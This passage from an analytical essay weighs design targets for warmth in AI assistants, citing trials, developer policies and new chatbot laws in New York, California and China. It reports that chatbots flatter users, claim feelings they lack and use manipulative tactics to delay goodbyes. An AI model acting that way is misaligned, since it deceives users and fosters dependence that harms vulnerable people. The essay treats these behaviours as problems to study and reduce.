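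Some people would still prefer a neutral tone even if warmth did no measurable harm. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to what she calls "pretend empathy". She thinks that people who become involved with a robot start to believe it is alive and loves them (Kitson, 2026, *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*). Kirk's trial supports this a little, since relationship-seeking models made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious. But the core of the objection doesn't depend on such effects. "I'm so sorry" normally means that someone is sorry, and when a machine produces the words, nobody is. The user therefore receives fake sympathy, even if it helps her sleep better.

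The usual reply is that a cold answer also harms a distressed person. If the grieving woman mentions her father's death and gets one sentence about coughing, she may feel foolish for bringing it up. Refusing to pretend therefore isn't automatically the kind or safe option, though this doesn't make pretence acceptable.

The two sides may have more room for agreement than it seems, because a chatbot can express empathy without pretending to feel anything. "That sounds like a very hard year" can be true whoever or whatever writes it, whereas "My heart sank when I read that" is false if the system has no feelings. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed felt understood by chatbots without believing that chatbots shared their feelings. Turkle could answer that a sympathetic sentence always implies that someone sympathises, and that people who talk to a chatbot often enough forget it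 doesn't share their feelings. Her objection is still much stronger when a chatbot invents feelings of its own than when it recognises the user's.

### Moderate warmth for everyone

A moderately warm assistant sounds like a sensible compromise. It would be pleasant enough for people to confide in, without the gushing that users find false. It would also resemble what most companies already offer, so few users would feel they had lost a friend.

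In Kirk's trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness. Given that pattern, a developer could reduce attachment by making the assistant either colder or so effusive that it repels people, but the second approach would also lose the benefit.

But the trial didn't vary the friendly traits separately. A reply could be moderately warm because it expresses plenty of empathy and no invented feelings, or because it has a little of each trait, and these versions may have very different effects. Until someone tests them separately, "moderate" is too vague a target for developers because it specifies how much warmth to add but not what kind.

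### A tone that fits the task

Developers could aim for an assistant that adapts its manner to the situation, as a good doctor can be brisk about a dose and gentle about a diagnosis. It could give warmth to people who need it while staying direct about code, sums and false beliefs. The adaptive models that Shi and colleagues trained were more honest than uniformly warm ones on one test, but did no better on some others.

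The main difficulty is that real messages often mix tasks. "Is this lump cancer?" is a medical question from a frightened person, and the assistant has to respond to both the question and the fear. It may sound cold if it treats the message as purely medical, or fail to tell her to see a doctor if it treats the message as purely emotional. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, lost some of its empathy on counselling questions when its instructions set different tones for different tasks.

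Matching tone to task also concentrates warmth in personal conversations, where reliance was highest in Kirk's trial. People who get warmth from an assistant only when they are upset might learn to bring it their distress more often. This is speculative, but developers could test it by comparing how often people return in distress when the assistant adapts its tone and when it keeps its tone constant.

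### Warmth without relationship-seeking

Fourth, developers could aim for an assistant that is warm but doesn't act as a friend. It would recognise the user's feelings but never claim to have its own, disagree when she is wrong, encourage her to spend time with other people and let her leave when she wants to. Reservoir Samples' *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on OpenAI's approach to emotional bonds with ChatGPT, favours a similar design, with a warm manner but no fictional backstory and no feelings or desires of the assistant's own.

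Several experiments suggest that these parts can go together. One of the FIGS prompts reduced sycophancy without making models colder, and Cheng's critical AI disagreed with people politely and empathetically. In the study of goodbyes, a kind farewell hardly delayed people who wanted to leave.

No long trial has tested the whole combination, though. People might become attached to any assistant that listens every night, whether or not it claims to have feelings, and many participants in Kirk's trial chose to say goodbye even to the coldest model. Encouraging human ties could also go badly. Suggesting a call to a friend may hurt someone who has just explained that she has no friends. She might need a bereavement group, a helpline or a reason to go to the library on Saturday.

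Companies may also dislike this target for commercial reasons. People were more willing to return to a sycophantic adviser than to a critical one, so a developer whose assistant disagrees honestly could lose some customers. Even so, this target has the most support, because it removes the behaviour that experiments have linked to harm and keeps most of what people seem to find comforting.

### Letting users choose

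In Cao's interviews, people differed in how much warmth they wanted from a chatbot, which is a good reason to let users decide. Adults who want a cheerful assistant shouldn't have to prove that it is good for them. ChatGPT users have been able to pick from several personalities since 2025, and OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

However, people choose a warmth setting based on what they want at the time. Someone who is lonely at night may pick the most affectionate setting, even if the next morning she would rather spend less time with the assistant. The people most at risk of dependence may also be the most likely to choose the warmest version. Many users never open the settings, so the developer still chooses for them by setting the default.

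A developer could let users change the assistant's style without letting them switch off its safeguards. The woman could choose more emoji and gentler phrasing, but no setting would make the assistant endorse the coughing plan or plead with her to stay. The developer could also let her set rules in advance, such as no chats after midnight except in an emergency. Most of the new laws start with minors, who need firmer limits because they have less experience of what a good friendship is like.

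### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe something close to the fourth target. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version asked for what the site techyes described as empathy without faked emotions, and for polite pushback when agreeing would be against the user's interests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company has since made it more explicit that models should respect and support users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

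*OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, from techyes, lists OpenAI's four principles for teenagers: putting safety first, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. An update on 18 August clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers and how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

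In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because they do us good, not because we feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. It wants Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support, though Turkle would presumably object to the word "cares". Anthropic also rules out white lies, including those told to be nice.

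Stated aims don't guarantee behaviour. In the FIGS tests, even recent models from both companies were sycophantic in at least a quarter of the relevant scenarios. Published safety tests also cover different risks. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and, according to Search Engine Journal, defines it as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

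OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. This is useful evidence about how ChatGPT responds to someone who seems dependent on it, but it isn't evidence that fewer people become dependent, because a user can read a good reply encouraging her to see her friends and still stay home talking to ChatGPT.

### What the law now requires

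New York, California and China have passed rules on a chatbot's manner as well as its handling of crises. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, covers 12 categories of unsafe features. The law's text is in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). California's Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the Chinese measures.

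| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive replies, except narrow tools such as customer service | Companion chatbots | Services offering ongoing emotional interaction, but not work assistants, education or question answering |
| People protected | Under 18 | Mainly under 18 | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly |
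| Claims of feeling | Banned | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Users must know they are talking to an AI |
| Flattery | Banned, but not defined | Operators must prevent praise that is excessive for the context | Excessive catering to users banned |
| Dependence | No simulated relationships or encouragement to self-isolate | No encouraging reliance for emotional support or frequent returns | No inducing dependence or damaging real relationships |
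| Memory | No personal or health details from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago | Off by default | Users can delete their history |
| Time | No limit | One hour per session and two per day by default | Reminders every two hours |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 for the main duties | 15 July 2026 |

The American laws will affect some adults too. In New York, a company may offer the banned features only to users it has established are not minors, so an adult who skips the age check could get the restricted version. California lets operators either determine users' ages or apply most of the children's protections to everyone. Adults also have some protections. According to the New York State Senate, companion chatbots in the state must direct suicidal users to crisis services and remind people at least once a day that they aren't talking to a human.

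These laws generally allow assistants to express empathy. If the grieving woman were 16, the warm, correct reply about coughing would probably be legal in New York, because it responds directly to feelings she has mentioned. The relationship-seeking reply would not, because it claims human emotion and a lost relative. But New York also bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. An assistant could presumably say that a plan is dangerous, but "I think you're making a mistake" might break the law, which is a problem for developers who want assistants to disagree honestly.

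Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). CCIA, a technology industry group, argued in *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that limits on emotional expression and personalisation would rule out some AI tutoring and drive minors to unregulated apps. The group's members have an interest in weaker rules, but the worry about tutoring is reasonable. California's wording deals with this better, because it still lets a tutor praise a child for good work.

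In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, Lecher (2026) reports that OpenAI supported California's law and that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is less strict than this. When the threat is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

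China's rules most directly address the tactics studied in the experiments on manipulation. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not keep her there by continuing to talk. This would cover a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say. The fines are small, at most about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. The rules exclude work assistants, which leaves a gap because people often seek comfort from general assistants built for other purposes.

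### One worried user, five assistants

Suppose the grieving woman starts to notice a flutter in her chest. Every night, she asks an assistant whether she is having a heart attack like her father's. She has had no pain and hasn't seen a doctor. Clinicians who treat health anxiety generally think repeated reassurance helps keep the anxiety going, because each answer brings brief relief and strengthens the habit of asking.

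A neutral assistant tells her that brief flutters are common and often harmless, that she should have them checked, and that she should call an ambulance if she has chest pain or faints. This is good advice on the first night. By the twelfth night she has already heard it many times, and a neutral answer can serve as reassurance just as well as a warm one. She may also find the answers so impersonal that she moves to a companion app.

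A moderately warm assistant gives her the same facts and adds that it understands why she is scared. She feels better and goes to sleep. The relief may be real each night without building up, as in the week-long study of loneliness. By the second week, she may find it hard to settle without the chat. If the training for warmth has also made the model less accurate with sad users, she is the kind of user who will get the extra errors.

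To fit its tone to the task, an assistant has to identify the task. A user who returns night after night may mostly be asking a medical question on the first night and mostly asking for comfort by the twelfth, even if her words are identical. The right response depends on this pattern, which an assistant can't detect if it looks at one message at a time.

Warmth without relationship-seeking works best if the assistant remembers the earlier nights. It could ask whether the flutter has changed, since it might miss an emergency if it assumes she is just anxious. If nothing has changed, it could tell her that her fear makes sense after losing her father, that she has asked about this most nights for a fortnight, and that another answer probably won't settle it. Then it could help her book an appointment and write down what to tell the doctor, and suggest that she ring her sister earlier in the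 evening, before the worry starts.

The drawback of remembering is that the company now holds a record of her symptoms and her grief. If she were 16, New York's law would also stop the assistant from using what she had said about her health on previous nights, so it would have to treat the twelfth night like the first. This would protect her from a company that exploits her worries, but it would also prevent an assistant designed to help her from detecting that they have become a habit.

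If she can choose the assistant's personality, her choice will depend on when she makes it. At eleven at night she may want the gentlest voice, but in the morning she might accept a rule that the assistant will check for new symptoms and won't go over old ones again. A developer could offer her that option after the first week instead of leaving her to find it in a menu.

### What to measure before and after release

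Developers need a way to measure whether a design stays within each limit. Many of the methods already exist in the studies described earlier.

| What to track | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 questions, compared with a neutral version | How often users act on answers that later prove wrong |
| Sycophancy and coldness | Separate scores for each over several messages | The same tests after every update |
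| Emotional dependence | Separation distress and wish for AI companionship after at least a month | Distress when the service is down or its personality changes |
| Unwise disclosure | The gap between who users think can read their chats and who can | How many users regret what they shared |
| Human ties and help-seeking | Calls and appointments after the same advice in a warm or neutral tone | Time with other people, and use of health services |
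| Freedom to leave | How the assistant replies to simulated goodbyes | Extra minutes spent after a real goodbye |

Tests before release can't rule out rare harms. If a trial of n people finds no cases of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). With no cases among 2,000 people, the rate could be up to 1 in 667, or 150,000 people among 100 million users. Comparing two versions takes even more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 case in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a developer would need about 23,500 people in each group.

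Only a company with a large product can run a study of that size, and only after release. It could ask adult users for consent, randomly give some of them a less warm version, and compare the groups several months later. The company would need a rule for stopping early if either group did badly, because the less warm version could be the harmful one.

Average scores aren't enough for this, because emotional use of ChatGPT voice mode was concentrated in a small group of users. A developer should look at people whose use keeps growing while their contact with others shrinks, and interview some of them before deciding that heavy use is the problem. It should also contact people who have stopped using the assistant. Some will have got bored or found it upsetting. A few may have left because they no longer needed it, which is a good outcome even though most engagement figures would count it as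 a loss.
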